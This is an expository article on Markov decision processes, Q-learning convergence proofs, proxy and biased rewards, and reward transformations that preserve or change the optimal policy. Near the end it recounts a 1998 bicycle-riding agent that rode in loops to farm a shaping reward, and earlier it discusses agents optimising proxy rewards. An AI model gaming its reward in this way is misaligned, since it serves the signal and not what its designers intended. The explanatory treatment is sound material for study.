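# How sensitive learned and optimal policies are to the reward function in Markov decision processes

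## Markov decision processes, rewards and what it means not to know the reward function

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step an agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the state it was in and the action it took. The model grew out of operations research in the 1950s, and people have since used it in ecology, economics, healthcare and telecommunications. It is the standard description of an agent's task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error.

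The environment determines most of an MDP. The laws of mechanics determine how a cart rolls, and the rules of chess determine which positions can follow which. But somebody chooses the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Murphy (2024) says the user has to pick rewards that encourage the desired behaviour.

An agent can find excellent behaviour without access to its reward function. The rewards it receives still determine what it learns to do, whether or not they reflect what the designer intended.

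### States, actions, rewards and returns

A finite MDP consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ (from 0 up to 1). P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s, or the average reward if the reward is random. The MDP also has a starting state, or a probability distribution μ over starting states.

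Balancing a pole on a cart is a classic case. The state consists of the pole's angle, its angular velocity, and the cart's position and speed. The actions are a push to the left and a push to the right, mechanics supplies the transitions, and the reward is 1 while the pole stands and 0 once it has fallen. (Angles and speeds vary continuously. The exact results below assume finitely many states and actions.)

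The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail when the state description is badly chosen, the environment changes over time, or the agent sees only part of the environment. The assumption also covers the reward, where it can fail in ordinary tasks. Murphy gives an example from the video game Minecraft, where a single frame rarely shows whether an agent has sheared a sheep to get wool, so researchers scored the last several frames together.

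A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole run, and the usual choice is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ below 1, the sum stays finite even over an endless run, provided the rewards are bounded. Discounting also gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. Murphy calculates that at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. One can also treat 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at each step, so that with γ = 0.9 a run lasts about ten steps on average. A reward of c at every step forever gives a return of c/(1 − γ), which is 10c when γ = 0.9.

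### Values and the Bellman equation

The value V^π(s) of a state s under a policy π is the expected return from starting in s and following π. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following π. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. V∗ and Q∗ are the values under an optimal policy.

Returns have a recursive structure: the return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking expectations, and assuming the best possible play afterwards, gives the Bellman optimality equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

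Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′)

The left side is the expected return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. On the right, R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the sum weights each possible next state s′ by its probability. Inside the sum, maxₐ′ selects the highest Q-value available in s′, since an optimal agent will take the action a′ with that value. The factor γ discounts all later rewards by one step.

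Each state-action pair has one such equation, and the optimal Q-values are the only solution to all of them. A policy that takes the action with the highest Q∗ in each state is optimal. Ties can produce several optimal policies, all with the same values, but every finite MDP has at least one that is deterministic.

The reward function appears in the equation only once, as the number R(s, a) for the given state-action pair. One can apply the equation without knowing the algebraic form of R or why R(s, a) has the value it does.

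### A two-state example

Consider an example process with two states, A and B, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The agent starts in A, where it has two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in A. "Go" gives a reward of 0 and moves it to B permanently. In B the agent has no choices and receives a reward of 1.1 at every step.

The value of B is a number x with x = 1.1 + 0.9x, so x = 11. Going from A pays nothing now and reaches B one step later:

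Q∗(A, go) = 0 + 0.9 × 11 = 9.9

Staying forever pays 1 at every step, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Since 10 exceeds 9.9, the best action in A is to stay, and the Bellman equation confirms it:

Q∗(A, stay) = 1 + 0.9 × max(10, 9.9) = 10

Moving to the new position loses the agent a reward of 1 in the first step and gains it 0.1 in every later step. After discounting, those gains add up to 0.9, so the agent should turn down the move even though the new position gives 10 per cent more reward per step forever.

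The difference of 0.1 between the two Q-values is the action gap in state A, the margin by which the best action beats the second best. It is about 1 per cent of either value. The best action also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.95, staying is worth 20 and going is worth 20.9, so the agent should go. Murphy therefore treats choosing γ as the designer's responsibility, just like choosing the reward.

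### Planning, learning from rewards and inferring rewards

The phrase "the agent does not know the reward function" can describe two quite different situations. Both are best understood by comparison with planning, where the agent does know the reward function.

In planning, the agent has R and P in full, as tables or formulas, and needs no experience. One standard method, value iteration, starts from any guess at the state values, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. In the two-state example, starting from zero everywhere, the first sweep gives 1 for A and 1.1 for B, and the second gives 1.9 and 2.09. After fifty sweeps the value for A is 9.95, and it converges to 10. Each sweep uses the reward of every action in every state, including B, even though the agent never visits B under the best policy.

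Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent has access to neither the reward function nor the transition function, as *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) states explicitly. The agent takes action a in state s, observes the next state s′ and the reward r, and records the sample. In the Bellman equation, r then replaces R(s, a), and the value of s′ replaces the weighted sum over all possible next states. Each sample is noisy, but algorithms such as Q-learning average out the noise over many samples.

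An agent that doesn't know the reward function can't judge an action without trying it. A planner can see in the table that B gives a reward of 1.1 and rule it out without going there. A learner has to visit B to find this out, and since no action leads back from B, it needs new runs from A before it can use what it learned.

The reward formula usually exists in the designer's code or in a game's scoring routine, and a program evaluates it at every step and passes the result to the agent. The reward function is therefore well defined even when the agent does not know its formula. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent estimates R and P from samples and then plans with those estimates.

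A learner can do without the reward formula, but it needs some source of reward information. From records of states and actions alone, it can estimate the transition probabilities but cannot learn what any step is worth, however long the records are. The same records fit a world in which B gives a reward of 1.1 and a world in which B gives none, yet going is worth 9.9 in the first and 0 in the second. Intrinsic reward methods drive an agent without any external signal, for instance through a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, but that bonus is still a reward, which the agent computes from a rule that a designer chose.

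Reward learning deals with the harder case, where nobody can write the reward down and no sensor provides it, but people can demonstrate what they want or recognise it when they see it. Researchers infer rewards from demonstrations, preferences between pairs of behaviours, and ratings, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds goal states. The MDP in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has a reward function, but the algorithm must infer it from a user's choices between two stretches of behaviour and the reasons the user gives. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can then train on the fitted reward.

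Here human judgement replaces the reward signal and a fitted function replaces the formula. Unlike planning and reinforcement learning, the method also needs an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they value. Even if that assumption is correct, the data may not determine the reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward from an expert's behaviour, is underspecified. In the two-state example, an expert who always stays gives evidence that staying is at least as good as going, but rewards of 1.1 and 0.5 for B fit the demonstration equally well.

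### True reward, proxy reward and regret

A reward can be wrong in any of these settings. A planner's formula may leave something out, a game's score may measure the wrong thing, and a fitted reward may be inaccurate for behaviour that nobody rated. These errors are separate from the agent's ignorance of the formula, since an agent can perfectly optimise the wrong objective when it has the complete formula and can optimise the right one from samples alone.

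Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a teacher who wants students to learn but bases the grade on the final exam alone, so students may skip the homework and cram the night before. The students optimise the grade, which is a proxy for learning. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in practice one should often think of any reward function as a proxy for the objective. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the imperfect one that the agent optimises. Work on reward learning needs the same distinction, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses r for a ground-truth reward that nobody can observe and r̂ for its learned approximation.

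Regret measures the damage. It is the true expected return of the best policy minus the true expected return of the policy the agent follows. If the rewards in the two-state example are the true ones, an agent that goes has a regret of 0.1. (The literature also uses the word for the shortfalls that pile up over the whole course of learning. Regret here concerns one fixed policy.)

All this assumes that a true reward exists. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. Murphy's view is that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. If no reward expresses the goal, regret has no definite meaning.

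### The occupancy measure

Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π from the starting distribution. J depends on the policy in a tangled way, because a different choice in one state alters how often the agent visits all the others. Its dependence on the reward is much simpler. For each state s and action a, let

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where t counts the steps from 0 and Pr is the probability under π. This is the occupancy measure, the discounted number of times that the policy is expected to take action a in state s. With η and R as vectors that have one entry per pair of state and action,

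J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) R(s, a) = η · R

This follows from the definition of the expected return, which is the sum over steps t of γᵗ times the expected reward at step t. The expected reward at step t is the sum over pairs (s, a) of the probability of that pair at step t times R(s, a). Because discounting makes the series converge, we can swap the two sums, and the total multiplying each R(s, a) is then η(s, a). Milosevic and Scherf (2025) write out each line of this derivation in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, but their η has an extra factor of 1 − γ, so its entries sum to 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ).

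The expected return of a fixed policy is therefore linear in the reward function. Doubling every reward doubles the expected return, and adding two reward functions adds their expected returns.

In the two-state example, with entries in the order (A, stay), (A, go), B, always staying has the occupancy measure (10, 0, 0). Going at once has the occupancy measure (0, 1, 9), because the agent takes "go" once and then spends every later step in B, and the discounted total of those later steps is 9. The reward vector is (1, 0, 1.1), and its dot products with these two measures are 10 and 9.9, as before.

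If the agent instead tosses a coin each time it is in A to decide whether to stay or go, its occupancy measure is roughly (0.91, 0.91, 8.18) and its return is 9.91. Its action probabilities are halfway between those of the two pure policies, but its return is far from halfway between theirs, so J is not linear in the policy. Its occupancy measure lies on the straight line between those of the pure policies, one eleventh of the way from going to staying, and its return is exactly one eleventh of the way from 9.9 to 10. Replacing the policy with its occupancy measure, as Wu and colleagues also do, therefore turns a nonlinear problem into a linear one.

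Which vectors can occur as occupancy measures? The entries cannot be negative, and the visits have to balance. For every state s,

Σₐ η(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) η(s′, a′)

The left side counts the discounted visits to s. The right side adds the chance of starting in s to the discounted flow into s from every state, including s itself. For state B under "go", the equation is 9 = 0.9 × (1 + 9). Every non-negative vector that satisfies this equation for every state is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing η(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the policy chooses a in s. The total is zero in states that the agent never reaches, so policies that differ only in those states share one occupancy measure.

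Because the conditions are linear, the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, the many-dimensional relative of a polygon. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Karwowski and colleagues prove that every other point is a mixture of these. They start with a policy that randomises and choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the first one sometimes takes. They then subtract as large a multiple of the deterministic occupancy measure as possible without making any entry negative. At least one entry becomes zero, so the remainder, once rescaled, is a valid occupancy measure that uses fewer actions. Repeating this step until no randomness remains expresses the original point as a weighted average of deterministic ones. Conversely, every deterministic policy gives a corner, since Wu and colleagues identify the corners with exactly the occupancy measures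 of deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the correspondence in both directions for processes that average costs over time instead of discounting them. In the two-state example, the polytope is a line segment with staying at one end and going at the other.

Finding the best policy now means maximising the linear function η · R over a polytope, which is a linear programme. A linear function on a polytope attains its maximum at a corner, which is another way to see why a deterministic best policy exists. Checking every corner is infeasible in all but tiny problems, since 20 states and 4 actions already give more than a trillion deterministic policies.

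The balance conditions don't involve the reward, so the transition probabilities, discount factor and starting distribution alone determine the polytope. The reward only sets the direction in which return increases, and changing it doesn't move the corners. The best policy stays the same if its corner still has the highest return, and otherwise jumps to another corner. In the two-state example, behaviour at the two ends of the segment differs as much as it can in that world, but the returns differ by 1 per cent.

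The first question is which policy learning converges to when the agent sees only the rewards it collects. The second is how much that policy changes when someone specifies the reward function differently.

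## How Q-learning finds the best policy from sampled rewards

Q-learning is the standard example of an algorithm that finds the best policy from rewards alone. Christopher Watkins introduced it in a 1989 doctoral thesis, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the full proof that it converges. The agent keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which is its current estimate of the optimal Q-value. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it changes that one entry:

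Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

The expression in square brackets is the target, a sampled version of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the target.

In the two-state example, suppose the entry for "go" is 9 and the entry for B has already reached its correct value of 11. The agent goes, receives a reward of 0 and lands in B. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. With a step size of 0.1, the new entry is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9.9 = 9.09. The correct value is 9.9, so the update has removed a tenth of the error.

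Later rewards affect an entry through other entries in the table. The first reward of 1.1 in B raises the entry for B, but the entry for "go" rises only when the agent next chooses "go".

The target also uses the highest entry for s′, whichever action the agent actually takes there. Q-learning can therefore learn the values of the best policy while the agent follows a different one, such as one that often acts at random. This matters because an agent that always takes the action with the highest entry can get stuck. Suppose the table starts at zero and the agent happens to stay first. The entry for "stay" rises to 0.1 while the entry for "go" remains 0, so the agent never goes. That happens to be the right behaviour at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.95 going is better.

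### What the theorem requires

Watkins and Dayan's theorem concerns a finite MDP with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, then every entry of the table converges to the optimal Q-value with probability 1. For each pair of state and action, the step sizes must satisfy

Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞

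where αᵢ is the step size at the i-th trial of that pair.

The first condition lets the table recover from any starting guess. Suppose the step sizes are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum. After all the updates, the starting guess would still have a weight of ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = ½, so a bad guess would distort the entry forever. The second condition makes the noise shrink toward zero. With a constant step size of 0.1, which violates this condition, the last few samples always carry noticeable weight. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both conditions.

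Watkins and Dayan call the requirement of infinitely many trials a strong condition, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random. The trials don't have to come from one continuous run, and in the two-state example they can't, because each run contains at most one trial of "go".

Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, prove that a single run of Q-learning isn't enough to learn the correct values when the agent can leave some states for good. Their counterexample has a reward of 1 in every state, one action per state and a discount factor of 0, so every correct value is 1. The agent visits some states only finitely often, so their table entries stop changing, and with a bad starting table the error never falls below a fixed positive amount.

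The greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q-table entry in each state, and it is optimal once the entries are accurate enough. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the convergence of the table to prove that the greedy policy's return converges to the best possible return with probability 1.

### Why the estimates converge

The proof combines a fact about the Bellman equation with a fact about averages. Let T be the operation that takes a table Q, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and returns the resulting table. For any two tables Q₁ and Q₂,

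max |TQ₁ − TQ₂| ≤ γ max |Q₁ − Q₂|

where each maximum runs over all states and actions. To see why, subtract the two right-hand sides. The reward R(s, a) appears in both and cancels. What remains is γ times an average, over next states, of the difference between the highest entries in the two tables. The highest entries in a state can't differ by more than the largest difference between individual entries, and averaging can't increase that difference.

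Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. At γ = 0.9, each application of T brings any two tables at least 10 per cent closer together. T leaves the optimal table Q∗ unchanged, so applying T repeatedly moves any starting table towards Q∗, which is why value iteration works. Because the reward cancels, the same shrinkage occurs for any reward function, whether or not it expresses what the designer wants.

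Q-learning can't compute T, since that takes the average reward and the transition probabilities. But its target is right on average. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected target for (s, a) is exactly the entry of TQ for that pair. Lee (2026), in *Switching Theory for Q-Learning*, writes the algorithm in this form. For the entry that the agent updates, it comes to

Q ← Q + α (TQ − Q + w)

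where w is noise with mean zero.

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro first proved a weaker form of the fact about averages in 1951. If we repeatedly move a number towards noisy samples with a fixed mean, and the step sizes satisfy the two conditions above, the number converges to that mean. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the number is the ordinary average of the samples.

In Q-learning the mean of the target moves as the table changes, but the contraction keeps shrinking the error. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and no entry is off by more than 10. The expected targets are then off by at most 9. After enough trials the noise has nearly averaged out, and no entry is off by much more than 9. From then on the expected targets are off by little more than 8.1, and the argument repeats until the error is as small as one likes. Tsitsiklis combined averaging and contraction in this general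 way in 1994, drawing on the theory of parallel algorithms that update one component at a time.

Watkins and Dayan's own proof instead uses an imaginary card game. The agent writes each experience (state, action, reward and next state) on a card and stacks the cards in order, with the starting table of estimates at the bottom. The stack defines an artificial decision process. To take action a in state s, a player goes down from the top to the first card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α, the step size of that experience. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state on it and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps looking. A player who reaches the bottom collects the starting estimate, and the game ends.

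After n experiences, the Q-learning table contains exactly the optimal Q-values of this game with n cards. As the stack grows, the game's average rewards and transition frequencies converge to those of the real process, so its optimal Q-values do too. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) rewrite this argument in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, using the theorem on averages as the only outside result.

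### A machine-checked proof

Convergence proofs in this field are easy to get wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists some published failures, including a conference paper whose erratum withdrew a main result and a textbook whose second edition repaired a major gap in the first. Zhang therefore proved in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, that Q-learning converges. Earlier projects had verified planning methods such as value iteration, and one theorem about random averaging, but not Q-learning on samples from a continuing run.

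The verified theorem assumes that the agent follows one fixed policy, under which it can get from every state-action pair to every other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. Then the table converges to Q∗ with probability 1. The proof tracks a smooth measure of the table's distance from Q∗ and shows that this measure falls on average, apart from small disturbances. Successive samples in a run depend on each other, so the proof groups them into longer and longer blocks, over which the dependence fades.

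The lower limit of 2/3 comes from this technique, not from Q-learning itself. The formal version also treats the reward as a fixed function of state and action, so it covers only random transitions, while Watkins and Dayan's theorem also allows random rewards. Zhang expects that the framework would need major changes to handle policy gradient methods or policies that change during learning.

### Noisy rewards and biased rewards

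Random rewards affect the limit only through their mean. Suppose B gives 0 or 2.2 with equal chance instead of a steady 1.1. Each target for B is 1.1 too high or 1.1 too low, and these errors average out. The entry for B still converges to 11, the entry for "go" to 9.9, and the agent still learns to stay. The result would be the same if B gave 110 once in a hundred steps and nothing otherwise, though learning would take far longer.

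The averaging depends on shrinking step sizes. With a constant step size of 0.1 and the random reward, the entry for B keeps fluctuating around 11 with a standard deviation of 0.78, and going looks better than staying whenever the entry remains above 11.11 for a while. Cutting the step size to 0.001 reduces the standard deviation to 0.078, but each visit then removes only 0.01 per cent of the remaining error instead of 1 per cent. Lee's general bound follows the same pattern. The error that remains under a constant step size α is at most of the order of √α, so cutting the step size a hundredfold reduces the bound tenfold.

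A fixed bias, by contrast, does not average out with more samples. Suppose B really gives 1.1 but a faulty sensor records 1.12. Every target for B is then 0.02 too high on average. The entry for B converges to 11.2, the entry for "go" to 10.08 and the entry for "stay" to 10.07, so the agent learns to go, and its regret is 0.1.

The convergence theorem still applies here. The contraction holds for the reported reward as well as the true one, so Q-learning converges to the best policy for the reported reward. Watkins and Dayan's proof requires samples to be unbiased only relative to the process that generates them, which includes the sensor. More data only makes the agent more certain to go. The noise also has to average to zero separately for every state and action. A sensor that reads 0.02 too high in B and 0.02 too low in A has an average error of zero across the two states, but it favours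 going even more strongly.

### How many samples it takes

The theorem guarantees convergence in the limit but gives no bound on how long the table takes to become useful. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... satisfy its conditions but can still make learning too slow to be useful in practice. In the two-state example with the steady reward of 1.1, the entry for B starts at 0 and should converge to 11. It is 5.8 after a thousand visits and 8.4 after a million. Because the target contains the old estimate, a visit with step size 1/n removes only a fraction 0.1/n of the error, so the error shrinks like n^(−0.1).

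Szepesvari found this slow rate in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (1997). When γ is close to 1, the bound on the error shrinks like t^(−R(1 − γ)), where R is the ratio of how often the agent tries the least-tried pair to how often it tries the most-tried pair. Larger step sizes can fix this and still satisfy the conditions. With step sizes of 1/(1 + 0.1n), the entry for B reaches 10.9 after a thousand visits.

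Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence rates that hold with probability 1 for samples from a continuing run. For step sizes c/(n + 1), the squared error shrinks faster than n^(−ζ) for every ζ below both 1 and 2(1 − κ)c, where κ is the factor by which the average update contracts. For B alone, κ is 0.9, so the exponent is 0.2 when c = 1, consistent with the slow convergence above, and close to 1 when c is 5 or more. For a whole table, κ is closer to 1 if the agent rarely tries some state-action pair.

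Finite-sample bounds answer a more practical question: how many samples guarantee that every entry is within ε of its correct value? Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled this for rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that supplies one fresh sample for every state and action in each round. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples that suffices is

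|S| |A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten thousand. Earlier analyses had a fifth power of 1/(1 − γ) at best. Li and colleagues also constructed a process with four states and two actions on which Q-learning really does need a number of rounds of order 1/((1 − γ)⁴ ε²), so better analysis can't reduce the fourth power any further.

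Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan achieve the best possible dependence, which is the third power. Q-learning has an extra factor because it tends to overestimate values. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is 9 or 11 with equal and independent chance. The higher of the two estimates is 11 three times out of four, so on average it is 10.5. The maximum in the target includes this excess, and the update passes it on to earlier states. With only one action there is no maximum to take, and Li and colleagues show that the third power is then enough. Unlike the error from a biased sensor, the overestimation disappears in the limit, so it slows learning but doesn't change the final policy.

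The accuracy an agent needs depends on the action gap. If every entry is off by less than half the gap, the best action still has the highest entry, but with larger errors the second-best action may have a higher one. The number of samples needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε², so an action gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many samples.

Counting visits in the two-state example gives the same ratio. Suppose B gives 0 or 2.2 at random and the agent knows everything except B's average reward, which it estimates from its visits. The agent will go, which is the wrong choice, if its estimate exceeds 1.111. After 100 visits, this happens if 51 or more of the rewards were high, which has a 46 per cent chance. The chance of a wrong choice is still about 16 per cent after 10,000 visits, and about 2 per cent after 40,000. If B gave 0 or 2 instead, the action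 gap would be 1 rather than 0.1, and the chance of a wrong choice would be about 1 per cent after 400 visits.

Storing and reusing old samples doesn't solve this problem. Watkins and Dayan point out that an agent that endlessly replays the same experiences converges to the best policy for the sample it observed. If 51 of its 100 recorded visits to B gave high rewards, it would learn to go and would keep making that choice.

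However, a wrong choice between nearly equal actions often loses little reward. Nanda and Chen state that if no entry is off by more than ε, the Q-values of the greedy policy fall short of the optimal ones by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), whatever the action gap. Those Q-values take the first action as given, and choosing it greedily can lose up to 2ε more. The total loss from any starting state is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε at γ = 0.9. An agent that only needs to be nearly optimal can thus stop learning long before it has identified the best action in every state.

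### Policies that change during learning

Most finite-sample results assume that the agent collects its data with one fixed policy. But the agent usually acts on its current Q-table, mostly taking the action that looks best and sometimes exploring. Watkins and Dayan's theorem covers this case as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but it gives no convergence rate. The rate is hard to analyse because the table affects which samples the agent collects, and those samples then change the table.

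Nanda and Chen analyse an agent that acts uniformly at random with a small probability and otherwise follows a softmax policy. A softmax policy gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability, and a temperature parameter controls how strongly it favours them. The only assumption about the environment is that some policy can get from every state to every other. The number of steps needed for an average error of ξ grows like 1/ξ², as it does with a fixed policy, but the other factors in the bound are worse because an agent that mostly repeats the actions with high Q-values takes longer to collect information about the rest.

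In return, the policy that the agent follows while learning improves too. Nanda and Chen bound its shortfall by the error in the table plus a term that grows with the amount of exploration. If exploration stays constant, so does that term. Exploring less shrinks the term but makes the table converge more slowly.

Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, let exploration fade over time and bound the total value that the agent loses during N steps of learning. They prove that the table still converges to Q∗ with probability 1. For a softmax policy with a slowly falling temperature, the bound includes a term that grows like N^(1 − b·gap/2), where gap is the smallest action gap in the process and b controls how fast exploration fades. The analysis only allows small values of b, because an agent that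 stops exploring too early learns too little. With the discount factor, largest reward and action gap of the two-state example, the exponent is at best 0.9994, so the bound on the average loss per step barely falls as N grows.

Singh and colleagues get a better guarantee by mixing in a slowly shrinking share of uniformly random actions. Their upper bound on the loss then grows roughly like N^0.9, whatever the action gap. For methods that add a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, the upper bound grows like √N. Ignoring constants, the two bounds for a million steps are about 250,000 and 1,000. Singh and colleagues leave open whether plain Q-learning really is this much worse or the analysis is loose.

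### Where the guarantee of optimality stops

All these results assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. A robot with a camera faces far more possible images than any table could hold, so practical systems compute Q-values from a formula whose weights are adjusted during learning. In the simplest version, which is linear, Q(s, a) is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. Updating the weights for one state also changes the estimates for other states, and the contraction argument no longer holds.

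An example with a single weight w shows how. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. There is only one action, all rewards are 0 and γ = 0.9. The formula estimates the value of state 1 as w and that of state 2 as 2w. Both correct values are 0, which the formula can represent exactly with w = 0.

An update in state 1 has the target 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is higher than the estimate w, so the update raises the weight by 0.8αw. In state 2 the target is also 1.8w, but the estimate is 2w, so the update lowers the weight by 0.4αw. If the agent samples both states equally often, the increases exceed the decreases and w grows without limit from any positive starting value. If it samples state 2 more than twice as often as state 1, w shrinks to 0. The sampling frequencies therefore determine whether learning converges here, whereas with a table they affect only its speed.

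Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, review later results for Q-learning with linear function approximation. This version can diverge, but Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that its weights stay bounded with probability 1 if the designer chooses the exploration policy and step sizes suitably. Liu and colleagues add the first convergence rates that hold with probability 1 and the first bounds that hold with high probability after finitely many steps.

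These rates describe how fast the weights approach a bounded region, not a single point. The weights may keep moving inside that region, and no theorem guarantees that the greedy policy there is optimal or even close to optimal. Liu and colleagues consider boundedness about the best result possible without strong assumptions about the problem.

The linear method does converge to a definite set of weights when the agent only estimates the value of one fixed policy from samples collected under that policy. Zhang verified this in Lean as well. But the weights only approximate that policy's value, and finding the best policy is a different task. Deep Q-networks, which replace the linear formula with a neural network, reached superhuman scores on Atari games in 2015 without a convergence guarantee.

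## Changes to the reward that leave the best policy the same

Tabular Q-learning converges to the best policy for whatever reward the agent receives, so changing the reward affects the final behaviour only if it changes which policies are best. Some changes never do this, even though they alter every reward the agent receives, but others that look just as harmless reverse the agent's choice.

### Scaling and shifting

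Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies the expected return of every policy by c, so the best policy doesn't change. With c = 100 in the two-state example, staying is worth 1,000 and going is worth 990. A negative factor reverses the ranking of the policies, and a factor of zero makes them all equally good.

A change to the reward function can preserve the order of the rewards and still alter the best policy. Squaring the rewards in the two-state example leaves the 1 for staying and the 0 for going unchanged but raises the 1.1 in B to 1.21. Going is then worth 0.9 × 12.1 = 10.89 while staying is still worth 10, so the best policy changes from staying to going.

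Adding a constant k to every reward doesn't change the best policy if the process never ends, because it adds k/(1 − γ) to every policy's return. But many tasks consist of episodes, which are runs that stop when something happens, such as the end of a game. If the agent's actions affect the length of an episode, a positive k rewards it for making episodes longer and a negative k for making them shorter, which can change the best policy.

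For the pole on the cart, subtracting 2 from every reward changes the reward from 1 to −1 while the pole stands and from 0 to −2 once it has fallen. If the process continues after the fall, the agent should still keep the pole up, because −1 per step is better than −2. If the episode ends at the fall, the agent gets −1 per step for balancing and nothing afterwards, so the best policy is to drop the pole as soon as possible.

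Adding a positive constant can make an agent put off finishing. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 for stepping through the exit, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. At γ = 0.9, an agent next to the exit should leave at once. If the designer adds 0.2 to every reward, leaving is worth 1.2 and wandering forever is worth 2.

### Moving reward between possible next states

The reward R(s, a, s′) can also depend on the state s′ that the agent reaches after taking action a in state s. The Bellman equation uses only the average of this reward over the possible next states, so any change that preserves the average for every state and action leaves all Q-values unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls such a change S′-redistribution and proves that two reward functions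 have the same optimal Q-values exactly when they differ by an S′-redistribution.

Suppose an action leads to state C or state D with equal chance and gives a reward of 1 in both cases. Rewards of 3 for reaching C and −1 for reaching D have the same average. Redistribution also allows any reward for a transition that never happens, because that transition has no weight in the average.

This freedom depends on the transition probabilities. If the action starts to reach C three times out of four, the original reward still averages 1 but the redistributed one averages 2. In the two-state example, "go" always succeeds, so a reward of 1,000 for choosing "go" and remaining in A makes no difference. If "go" fails once in a hundred attempts in a new environment, that reward adds 10 to the average reward per attempt, and the agent should keep choosing "go".

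Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, redistribution in the old environment can produce any average reward in the new one. A reward that gives perfect behaviour in a simulator may therefore guarantee nothing about how a real robot with slightly different mechanics behaves.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add rewards for partial progress so that an agent learns faster. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) recounts a case from 1998 in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, using an extra reward that seemed reasonable. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly.

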